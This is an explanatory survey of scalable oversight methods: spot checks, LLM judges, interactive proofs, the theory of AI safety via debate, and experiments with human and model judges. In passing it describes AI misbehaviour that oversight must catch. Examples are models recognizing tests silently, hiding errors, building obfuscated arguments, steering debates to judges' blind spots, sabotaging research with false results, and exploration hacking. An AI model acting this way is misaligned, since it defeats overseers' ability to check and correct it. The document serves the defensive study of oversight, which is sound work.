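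An overseer can also mix in questions whose answers they already know. Checking these answers takes no expertise, and if the questions look like the rest of the work, the system cannot tell which answers the overseer will check. With 59 such questions, the overseer has a 95% chance of catching at least one error from a system that gets 5% of them wrong. But questions with known answers may be easier than the real work or look more like a test, and the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found that the model sometimes recognized tests without saying so.

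An overseer can measure how well a reviewer catches errors by planting some in the work. If the reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted errors, they seem to catch about three quarters of errors. If they also find six real errors, that suggests there are about eight in total and two remain. This estimate will be too optimistic if the real errors are harder to find than the planted ones, as they probably are when a system has learned to hide them.

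### Checking one part of a speaker's case

A system's own claims can help an overseer decide what to check, even if it makes them only to get approval. Glazer and Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) analyses a listener who can verify only one of two facts behind a speaker's request. In one of its examples, a job applicant describes two earlier jobs, and the employer has time to interview only one previous employer.

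Suppose the applicant's performance in each job is scored between 0 and 1, with all combinations of scores equally likely, and the employer wants to hire only if the two scores add up to at least 1. An employer who ignores what the applicant says, checks the first job and hires if its score is at least 1/2 makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. An employer who asks the applicant to name a job with a score of at least 2/3, and hires only if that score is verified, makes the wrong decision a sixth of the time. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that no rule does better.

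The employer demands 2/3 because the applicant will name the better job. An overseer who lets a system choose its own evidence should raise the standard for the same reason.

Some mistakes are unavoidable with a single check. Suppose one applicant did well in both jobs, another did well only in the first job, and a third did well only in the second. The employer wants only the applicant who did well in both, but the other two can claim that they did too, and one interview can expose only one of them. Whatever rule the employer uses, the probabilities of a wrong decision about the three applicants add up to at least 1.

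The listener can also keep the probability of error to 1/3 or less by choosing between two strategies. Let δ be the share of requests that deserve approval. Rejecting everything is wrong with probability δ. The listener can instead ask for both facts and toss a coin to decide which to verify. Honest speakers with a good case always pass. Speakers without a good case must lie about at least one fact, so the listener catches them at least half the time and is wrong with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of δ and (1 − δ)/2 is never more than 1/3.

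Glazer and Rubinstein proved that the best rule for two facts never needs more randomness than a fair coin, and in the hiring example it needs none. The coin helps when neither fact means much alone. Suppose a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one of them. If each testimony has ten equally likely versions, tossing a coin to choose the witness gives the wrong decision in 5% of cases, while the best rule without a coin is wrong in 9%.

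These results assume that a check always reveals the truth and, mostly, that there are only two facts. In an argument with 1,000 steps, a speaker may need to lie about only one, and a single random check then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the lie.

### Stretching true labels with a cheap judge

Developers can estimate a system's accuracy by having a cheap model judge all of its answers and having people label a small sample. Suppose the judge approves 85% of 10,000 answers. If its approval rate on the sample is 5 percentage points higher than the share people labeled correct, the corrected estimate of the system's accuracy is 80%.

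*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit on how much such corrections can reduce the number of human labels needed. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the ground truth, the judge can reduce that number by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), no matter how many answers it judges. When the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the system's answers, ρ² is at most 1/2, so the factor is at most 2. For example, a measurement that takes 900 human labels without the judge takes at least 450 with it.

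High accuracy alone doesn't make a judge useful here, because even one that approves everything is usually right about a strong system. Dorner and colleagues computed the best possible savings factor on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, and it was often well below 2. It clearly exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one.

The limit is less strict for a judge with a local knowledge advantage. Under a more general version of the theorem, a judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the system can make a set of labels as useful as one up to 20 times larger. Dorner and colleagues therefore note an exception to their pessimistic result for tasks where judging is much easier than answering.

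In October 2026, Choi and colleagues compared how many human labels were needed when a model judged answers and when people labelled them directly. Eight models judged each other's answers, which gave 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro and 56 on questions with images. When a model was the judge, human labels were used only to measure its error rates. Using a judge reduced the number of human labels in six of the text pairs and in none of the image pairs. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the small model Llama-3.1-8B, where direct labelling needed 1.45 times as many labels as using the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it as a judge would have taken four times as many human labels as direct labelling.

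The cost of running the judge reduces the savings further. In the six successful pairs, the judge saved money only if a human label cost more than a certain threshold, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 across the pairs. These thresholds exclude the cost of finding enough wrong answers to measure the judge's errors.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to judges, because this method ignores the direct evidence about the system in the human labels. The method Dorner and colleagues analysed uses that evidence and can give a useless judge no weight, so in theory it never does worse than direct labelling. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) improved on existing corrections by limiting the judge's estimated error rates to a plausible range. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when combined with grouping answers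 by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

All these methods estimate how often a system is wrong, but they don't identify the wrong answers. A hospital that learns that 3% of a system's recommendations are wrong still doesn't know which patients the wrong ones affect.

### Questioning a model about one claim

A person can decide whether to accept a particular claim by questioning the model that made it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when this gives a guarantee. In computer science, an interactive proof is a procedure in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. The verifier needs checks with a known upper limit, q, on the chance that a false claim passes, whatever the prover says.

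Suppose a model outputs a grid of numbers, C, as the product of two large grids, A and B. The verifier picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so q is 1/2. A wrong product passes ten independent checks with probability at most (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

People also make mistakes when they check. If a person carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, the limit for one check becomes

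1 − c(1 − q).

With c = 0.9, the limit for each check is 0.55, and the chance that a wrong product passes ten checks can be as high as 1 in 395. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once the limits multiplied together fall to a level chosen beforehand. The guarantee covers the whole conversation, so the person doesn't have to fix the number of questions in advance.

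Few claims allow checks this strong. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements. If it breaks just one, checking a requirement at random misses the problem 99% of the time. A person who checks correctly 90% of the time would need to see the schedule pass more than 300 checks to keep the chance of accepting a bad one below 5%.

Running this many checks also makes true claims more likely to be rejected, because a single mistake can lead to rejection. If the model always answers properly and the person makes a mistake in only one check in 1,000, the person needs 299 checks, and the chance of accepting a good schedule is only guaranteed to be at least 74%.

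Multiplying the limits does not require independent checks, but each limit must hold whatever conversation came before the check. Follow-up questions can break this condition, because a model can give an odd but correct answer that draws the person's attention away from the real flaw. The next question may then have no chance of exposing the flaw, in which case passing it is not evidence that the flaw is absent.

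Zhang and colleagues solve this by making some questions random. In each round, the person asks a random reference question with a probability λ fixed beforehand, and otherwise whatever they like. If the reference question exposes a false claim with probability ρ, then q = 1 − λρ, even if the other questions expose nothing. In the multiplication example, making half the questions random raises q from 1/2 to 3/4, so reaching 1 in 1,024 takes 25 checks instead of ten.

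Nobody has yet tested the procedure with people, but Zhang and colleagues reported simulations in which one model questioned another freely, without random checks. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right first answers and 15% of its wrong ones without a revision. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval no longer indicated that an answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with GPT-5.5 on the same test, accepting 73% of its right first answers, but it still accepted 37% of the wrong ones.

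### Rare disasters and parts that look sound

Sampling is a poor defence against rare, irreversible errors. Suppose one in 100,000 of an AI agent's actions permanently deletes important data. A million actions will include about ten such deletions, and an overseer who audits 5% of actions will usually see one or none. Even then, the audit comes after the data is gone. A penalty may not help either, because the model may never have made this mistake in training. The overseer can instead require approval before every deletion, but this only works for dangers someone has anticipated.

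Sampling also fails when every part looks sound and the problem lies in how the parts fit together. Suppose two of a conference's 100 sessions have the same speaker and overlap in time. Checking sessions one at a time will never reveal the conflict. If the overseer picks 20 sessions at random and compares them all with each other, the chance of having picked both conflicting sessions is 20/100 × 19/99, or 3.8%. If the problem involved three sessions, the chance of having picked all three would be 0.7%.

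An overseer checking a schedule can at least list all 4,950 pairs of sessions, but nobody can list every way the parts of a large program might interact. One function may record what users type, another may save the record to a file, and a third may upload the file. Each can look harmless to a reviewer who sees only that function.

Arguments are also hard to spot-check. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. An overseer's task is much easier if someone who has studied the whole argument, such as an opponent in a debate, points out where to look. With the conference schedule, the overseer would then have to compare only one pair of sessions.

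## Why might debate let a judge decide by checking one small claim?

Suppose a proposer reports that a calculation of 1,000 steps ends in 42. A critic disagrees, and the judge has time to check only one step. If a single mistake made the result wrong, a random check will miss it 99.9% of the time. In a debate, the critic can lead the judge to the mistake instead.

The proposer states the intermediate result after step 500. This splits the claim into two smaller ones, that steps 1 to 500 lead to the intermediate result and that steps 501 to 1,000 lead from there to 42. If 42 is wrong, at least one of these is false, whatever intermediate result the proposer gives. The critic picks a false one, the proposer states the result halfway through it, and the critic picks again, which shrinks the dispute to 250 steps, then 125. After ten rounds only one step is left, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and the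 judge carries it out to see who was right. If 42 is correct, an honest proposer gives correct intermediate results, and the critic can only lead the judge to a correct step.

This works only if the critic can find the error and the judge can check the last claim. The judge does not need to know what the calculation is for or how to do the other 999 steps. A calculation of a million steps would take only 20 rounds.

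The same method works for claims about large collections. In an example from *AI safety via debate*, the proposer states how many primes are below some number. There are 78,498 below one million, but suppose the proposer says 78,499. It then has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. These must add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong. Repeating this split on a wrong half narrows the dispute to a single number after 20 rounds. The judge only has to check some sums and test whether that number is prime.

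A debate about an everyday question can also follow a single path, even though everyday arguments do not divide so neatly. In another of the paper's examples, one debater recommends Alaska for a vacation, and the other suggests Bali because it is warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither lists every advantage of each place, and a debater who switches to Hawaii loses. The judge may feel sure after any of these statements and be wrong, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

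### From one quick check to PSPACE

*AI safety via debate* supports this idea with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. A method takes polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists usually treat such methods as feasible, and methods that take around 2ⁿ steps as infeasible for large n. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and the quick check that defines NP also takes polynomial time.

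A judge limited to polynomial time can answer questions in P alone, and questions in NP if a model supplies the solution. Critiques, and critiques of critiques, add further levels. If the number of levels can itself grow polynomially with the size of the question q, the claim under debate has the form

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …),

where H is the judge's quick check at the end. The proposer chooses x₁, x₃ and so on to make the judge say yes, and the critic chooses x₂, x₄ and so on to make the judge say no. The proposer can force a yes exactly when the formula is true.

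Formulas of this kind capture all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. So for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right answer when both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. It also includes simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps, if each state has a short description. The halving method settles a dispute about a simulation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps in 100 rounds.

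The theorem places no limit on the debaters' computing power. A proposer defending the simulation honestly has to know its state after 2⁹⁹ steps, which no real model could compute one step at a time. Irving, Christiano and Amodei call the result an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. They take it as a sign that the judge's limits need not be what constrains the models. They also treat debate's central assumption, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, as something to test in each setting.

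### Keeping the honest side's work feasible

Five years later, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for the honest debater to have unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest debater wins with a polynomial amount of work, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

In one simple version of debate, the proposer writes out the whole calculation, the critic names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the calculation is. For example, if a model drafts a contract and justifies every passage, a human rater has to look at only a small, fixed number of sentences.

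Interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions a single prover, also reach PSPACE, but they need a precise mathematical description of the task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems fail when part of the task is a black box, something one can query but not inspect, such as a person's judgment. Competition between two debaters makes efficient checking possible again. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since shown that a single prover can be enough for some tasks with a black box, for instance when a small share of wrong answers from the black box would not change the final result.

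People also answer the same question differently, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the proposer predict how people would answer. In their example, the proposer reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out studies with clear flaws. For each study, it states the probability that a human rater would see a clear flaw, say 75%. If the critic disputes this figure, raters look at that one study, and the proposer wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

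The number of ratings the judge needs depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small shifts in these probabilities. If shifting each of them by at most δ changes the probability of a given conclusion by at most Kδ, the judge needs a number of ratings proportional to K², regardless of the number of steps. With the constants in the paper, though, even K = 1 requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because the judge has to measure a probability to within a sixth of a percentage point. A version of the proof that the researchers checked in Lean has different constants.

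A more basic limitation is that the proposer must write out its full argument in steps that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long to produce even when the model's calculation is short. A chess player may see at a glance that a position is lost, but proving it to a beginner would require covering every possible defence.

### Twenty-three bits for a million gates

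The judge's share of the work can be tiny. In February 2026, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how many bits of a debate a judge has to read. They describe a calculation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads

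log₂(s) + 3

bits at most. The first part is the number of the gate, and the other three bits are its output and two inputs. For a million gates this comes to about 23 bits, and 20 of them only tell the judge where to look.

If the right answer depends on all n bits of the question, as it does for most questions, the judge has to read at least about log₂(n) bits under any protocol. This is because a judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the ones before, has fewer than 2^ℓ different bits it could reach. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a small multiple of log n is also enough for every problem in PSPACE. The exact class of problems for which this is enough is slightly larger, since it allows a fixed hint for each length of question.

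These figures cover only what the judge reads. In the example, the proposer still writes down a million gate outputs, and the general result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Errors that neither debater can find

If nobody writes out the full argument, the critic has to work out in each round which part contains the error. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported that this often failed when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument, which both sides knew to be wrong although neither could find the mistake.

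A standard test quickly shows that a 600-digit product of two 300-digit primes is not prime, but it does not reveal a factor. Suppose a dishonest proposer claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. The critic knows that one of these claims is false, but to identify the false claim reliably in every round, it would have to find a factor, which is infeasible for a number this large. If it guesses instead, after about 1,000 rounds it will almost certainly arrive at a number that really is not a factor. The judge checks that number and rules for the proposer.

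Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would cause trouble in practice, because the critic could explain that testing for primality is much easier than factoring. Their physics arguments were harder to expose. To build one, a dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It asserts the subclaim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats. Eventually it either is defending something true or has enough false assumptions to prove anything it wants.

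A judge cannot distrust arguments just because they are long, since honest ones can be long too. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, about 30 claims covered less than half of the argument. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side, and Barnes and Christiano considered that unreasonable to expect.

Suppose both debaters agree that any given step is probably fine, but the critic says there is an error somewhere in the proposer's 1,000 steps. If the judge sides with the proposer whenever nobody can locate an error, obfuscated arguments win. If the judge sides with the critic, a dishonest critic can defeat any long, correct argument by making the same complaint. Checking a few steps hardly helps, since nearly every step is right even in a flawed argument.

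Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw in it if one existed. Such an argument must be short, or so robust that only many errors together could overturn it. They believed many important decisions have no argument of either kind. An expert's confidence may rest on years of experience, and the expert may be unable to turn it into steps a layperson can check.

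### Betting on where the error is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, responded by no longer requiring the critic to locate the error. They first published the protocol in 2025 and corrected its main theorem in July 2026. It works as follows:

1. One debater, the prover, answers the question. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
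2. The prover divides the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for these.
3. The prover can earn a reward by correctly saying whether the estimator's earlier probability was too high or too low, compared with what its new probabilities imply. The reward is larger when the discrepancy is larger.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the debate continues with that.
5. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities.

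Suppose a dishonest prover divides a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the other debater, the estimator, has any idea which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% probability of being true. If the prover picks one for the judge to check and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 in the other, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator only needs to know as much as the prover does about which subclaim is false.

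The prover also receives an initial reward based on how well its answer matches the estimator's first probability. If the estimator is well calibrated, this reward favours correct answers. If the estimator instead gives low probabilities to true claims, an honest prover beats it by pointing out the discrepancies. Later rounds count for more, so a late correction outweighs the prover's earlier losses.

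The proof that the estimator can keep up with a dishonest prover shows that a suitable estimator of limited size exists. It uses a procedure that adjusts the estimator's probabilities until the prover cannot distinguish them from the truth. Nobody can run this procedure because it needs the true answers, so training would have to find a suitable estimator. The bound on the estimator's size also contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

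The theorem also assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim an honest argument relies on, and that the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, when each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, however the errors are related. When ρ is low, a few errors have little effect on the conclusion.

If no stable argument exists, an honest prover may lose even when it knows the right answer, because the protocol cannot distinguish its argument from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer kind of failure. Their guarantee against dishonest provers does not require a stable argument, but it holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still get any one question wrong. Researchers have begun trying to train models with the protocol.

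### Arguments that cannot afford a single mistake

In October 2026, four of the same researchers replaced the probabilities with a simpler rule in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The critic can either choose a subclaim to debate further or show that the proposer's argument is too sensitive to errors in its subclaims. If the critic shows this, the proposer loses.

Suppose a proposer defends a statistical assumption by saying that most of the relevant papers support it, and lists two thirds of them as both correct and supportive. If no more than half actually are both, then at least a sixth of all the papers are listed wrongly, which is at least a quarter of the list. A critic who picks a listed paper at random therefore has at least a 25% chance of exposing a false claim, and eleven independent picks raise this to at least about 96%.

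If the proposer instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, one bad paper would overturn the majority, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rule, the critic can object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error, and the proposer has to find a less sensitive argument or lose.

Li and colleagues use the same measure of stability, ρ, which is 4 for the claim about two thirds of the papers. In each round, the critic has at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a false subclaim, if there is one, so after d rounds it has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of still following an error. The debaters must therefore repeat the debate about ρᵈ times to catch the error reliably. With two rounds of 99 papers each, they would need dozens of debates, whereas a full check would cover 9,801 claims.

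The same formula applies to the 1,000-step calculation if the critic cannot find the mistake. Each half must be correct for the whole to be correct, so ρ = 2, and ten rounds give 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Halving is fast only because the critic knows which half is wrong, and without that knowledge the critic would do no better than picking steps at random.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can improve much on ρᵈ if it treats human judgment as a black box. To do better, researchers would have to use some regularity in how people judge. Alternatively, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims, where a single error is fatal, and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

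The new guarantee is stronger than the earlier prover-estimator theorem in two ways. It covers every individual question that has a sufficiently stable argument, and it makes honesty the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. The earlier theorem guarantees only that, for any fixed prover strategy, some estimator does well against it. Li and colleagues expect the stronger property to make training easier and more stable.

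### Judges who make predictable mistakes

An argument's stability limits the damage from false subclaims, but these protocols still assume the human answers at the end are correct. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked whether debate could work when the judge answers some questions wrongly, but left the problem open.

A judge's mistakes do more harm in a debate than in a random check. If a judge gets 1% of the steps in a calculation wrong, a random check has a 1% chance of hitting one of those steps. In a debate, a dishonest proposer who knows which steps they are can put its error in one of them, and an honest critic will then lead the judge to it. Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, describes this in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* as debaters steering arguments towards the judge's blind spots. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised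 by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes an experiment, planned for 400 people, on whether human judges favour a debater that exploits a bias such as a preference for jargon or length.

Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. If nine jurors are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 98% of the time. But if the debaters find a question on which a shared bias leaves each juror with only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right just 27% of the time, which is worse than a single juror. Model judges seem to share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine model judges was equivalent to only about two independent ones.

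Another approach, in Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, is to assume that people answer at most a small share ε of questions wrongly, without anyone knowing which. In the protocol it sketches, the critic may tamper with some of the human answers, so an honest proposer presumably needs an argument that does not depend on any small set of them. But the assumed error rate applies to a fixed distribution of questions, and debaters may prefer unusual questions. Researchers would have to test how often people are wrong on the questions that debates produce.

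### Learning what the judge will accept

Most of this theory also assumes that the debaters know how the judge decides, but a model in training has to learn this from verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues studied this problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026). They argue that learning matters more than the comparison with PSPACE suggests, because an AI system is still a computer and is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of PSPACE problems. Its advantage over people probably comes from what it has learned about the world.

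In Lechner and colleagues' model, the debaters face a series of yes-or-no questions. In each round, the proposer gives an answer, the two sides exchange arguments, and the judge decides whether the debate supports the answer. The debaters know a set of rules the judge might follow, but not which one the judge uses. They see each verdict but never the true answer. The researchers count how often the proposer's answer is wrong.

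Researchers found cases in which debaters who try to beat each other cannot learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate make only a fixed number of mistakes. When the judge's rule is unknown, a verdict both decides who wins and reveals how the judge thinks. Debaters who want to win have little reason to choose the arguments that reveal most. This does not mean that cooperation is safer in general, because the cooperating debaters in the model share the goal of learning the truth. Developers set AI systems against each other because they cannot take that goal for granted.

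Wrong verdicts can also cause a disproportionate number of mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true label after each answer, a good method can bring its error rate close to the share of labels that are wrong. Lechner and colleagues proved that in some cases this is impossible in debate. For every d > 1, they constructed a problem that debaters can learn with at most d mistakes if all verdicts are right. With k wrong verdicts, any deterministic learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d × k. If d is 20 and 1% of verdicts are wrong, on the order of 20% of answers could be mistaken. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how closely real training resembles them.

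### Between the theorems and a trained model

The theorems guarantee that honest debaters have good strategies under stated conditions. They do not show that training will produce debaters who use them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to add. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

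1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters who play this well give wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small while the company uses the agent, because training continues.
4. That share of wrong answers cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome.

The theorems about debate apply mainly to the second claim, and they hold only if arguments are stable and human answers are reliable. The first claim can fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training never rewards them. A debater might hold back a strong counterargument that it does not want people to know about. One test Buhl and colleagues suggest is to keep the proposer fixed and train the critic further. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, the critic was probably already close to its best play. They say nobody yet knows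 how to rule out exploration hacking robustly.

The fourth claim restricts where a developer could use debate. In the sketch, the agent works in an isolated datacentre that the company regularly resets, so that a few actions cannot do much harm. A small error rate would not be reassuring if a single mistake by the agent could be irreversible.

Even when the verdict is correct, a debater may have influenced the judge on some other matter. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can often win with many different sets of accurate statements, so it can choose, order and frame its statements to exert this influence. In the setting they analysed, the effect can be small in each round and still add up over a long debate. They propose an additional check for persistent deviations, which reduces the debater's freedom to do this but doesn't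 remove it.

No theorem can establish that a particular person or model can check the final claim. The proofs treat the judge as a procedure whose answers are usually correct. Whether real judges come close enough to this is an empirical question, and experiments with people and models have given mixed results.

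## Have debates helped judges who know less than the debaters?

Researchers test debate with real judges by having two people or two models argue for opposite answers and counting how often a less informed judge picks the right one. In the experiments described here, nobody trains the debaters on the judge's verdicts. The format is usually looser than in the protocols of the last section, because the judge reads the whole exchange instead of checking a single claim at the end. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study this free-form format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Results have depended mainly on whether the judge lacks a document, a skill or a correct belief.

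### When the judge cannot read the text

The earliest of these experiments found no benefit. They used hard questions from QuALITY, the reading comprehension test from the first sandwiching trial. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), people who had not read the passage saw arguments for competing answers, which had little or no effect on their accuracy. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counterarguments, but people still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

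A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Michael and colleagues, reported a clear benefit from debate on the same test. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. They could read the science fiction story, but the judge could not. After each round, the judge could ask questions, then either decide or continue for a small deduction from their score. In the consultancy comparison, a single expert defended a randomly chosen answer, which was wrong half the time.

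*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with models as debaters and both people and models as judges.

| Debaters and judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | near 50% | 74% | 84% |
| People judging models (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
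| Models judging models (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The first figure for a judge alone is an estimate because Michael and colleagues did not test judges without debaters. But in 91% of their debates, the judge started out between 45% and 55% sure of either answer. In Khan and colleagues' study, a model judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed more than half of the gap between a model judging alone and one with the whole story.

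Better debaters made debate more useful. When Michael and colleagues had GPT-4 argue instead of people, they found no difference between debate and consultancy. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by having them write up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This raised the judge's accuracy in debate because it helped the side with the right answer more than the other side. It lowered accuracy in consultancy because it mainly helped consultants defending wrong answers.

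The judges' confidence also helped indicate whether they were right. When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts in which human judges were at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Letting human judges ask the debaters questions did not change their accuracy.

### What a verified quotation gives the judge

In both studies, debaters could quote from the story, and software marked a quotation as genuine if it matched the text exactly, so the judge could be sure the words were in the story without trusting the debater. Under the limits that Michael and colleagues set, a round of debate revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story.

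A genuine quotation can still mislead. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain meant to strand the crew. One debater quotes a sentence in which the captain cuts the fuel line. The other debater, who has also read the story, quotes the next sentence, in which the captain realizes it was the wrong line. The judge can answer the question by understanding those two sentences. A consultant arguing that the captain meant to strand the crew would leave out the second sentence, and the judge would have no particular reason to ask for it.

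The judges' mistakes fit this explanation. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. After debate, the most common problem, found in 46% of wrong verdicts, was that the debater with the right answer missed an important argument or piece of evidence. More skilled debaters should miss less, while more skilled consultants should be better at hiding evidence. In a third of the wrong verdicts after debate, the judge had stopped too early, for instance right after changing their mind, before the debaters could respond.

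If nothing verifies the debaters' quotations, a dishonest debater can invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. Khan and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to debates in which the judge receives verified evidence. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) describes the same danger for a judge that cannot see the image under discussion and may be convinced by an eloquent but invented description. Outside reading comprehension, other evidence would have to replace quotations, and Khan and colleagues suggest simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics.

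### When the judge has all the information

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), tested debate on nine sets of questions. In three of them, the debaters had an article that the judge could not read. Most of the important differences between a person and a very capable AI system will not come from a hidden document, so in the other six sets the judge had the same information as the debaters and was usually a weaker model. These six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and one included images.

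Debate beat consultancy on every set. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate clearly helped compared with judging alone, but giving the judge the article helped more. On the other sets, a judge weaker than the debaters did little or no better with debate than alone. Changing the number of rounds or asking the judge to reason step by step made little difference. Stronger debaters improved the judge's accuracy, but less than in earlier studies.

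Other experiments from 2024 on school mathematics problems had similar results. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and often no better than having the judge answer alone. More persuasive debaters had made the judge more accurate in experiments with hidden texts, but they did not do so here.

Seeing a second calculation may not help a judge that cannot follow the first. In these debates, nothing confirmed that a step in an argument was valid, whereas software can confirm that a sentence appears in a story. Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate can still help when no information is hidden from the judge, if the critic classifies answers better than the judge does and the judge checks the criticism.

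Kenton and colleagues suggest that the results may also be weak because developers mostly train models to answer questions directly, which leaves them with little practice at judging debates. If so, the experiments underestimate what a judge with practice could do.

### Letting the experts settle the dispute

Debaters who must defend a fixed answer cannot concede, even when the other side convinces them. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let debaters change their answers. Two models that have given different answers look for the crux of their disagreement, such as a disputed premise or step, and each may then keep its answer or adopt the other's. After at most five rounds, a weaker model reads the exchange and decides.

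They tested this on 620 graduate-level and similarly hard multiple-choice questions, keeping only those that one of the two models got right and the other got wrong. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and the small model Gemma-3-4B. The last row of the table shows what a judge would score by always accepting the answer of the more accurate model in the pair.

| Judge's accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
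|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
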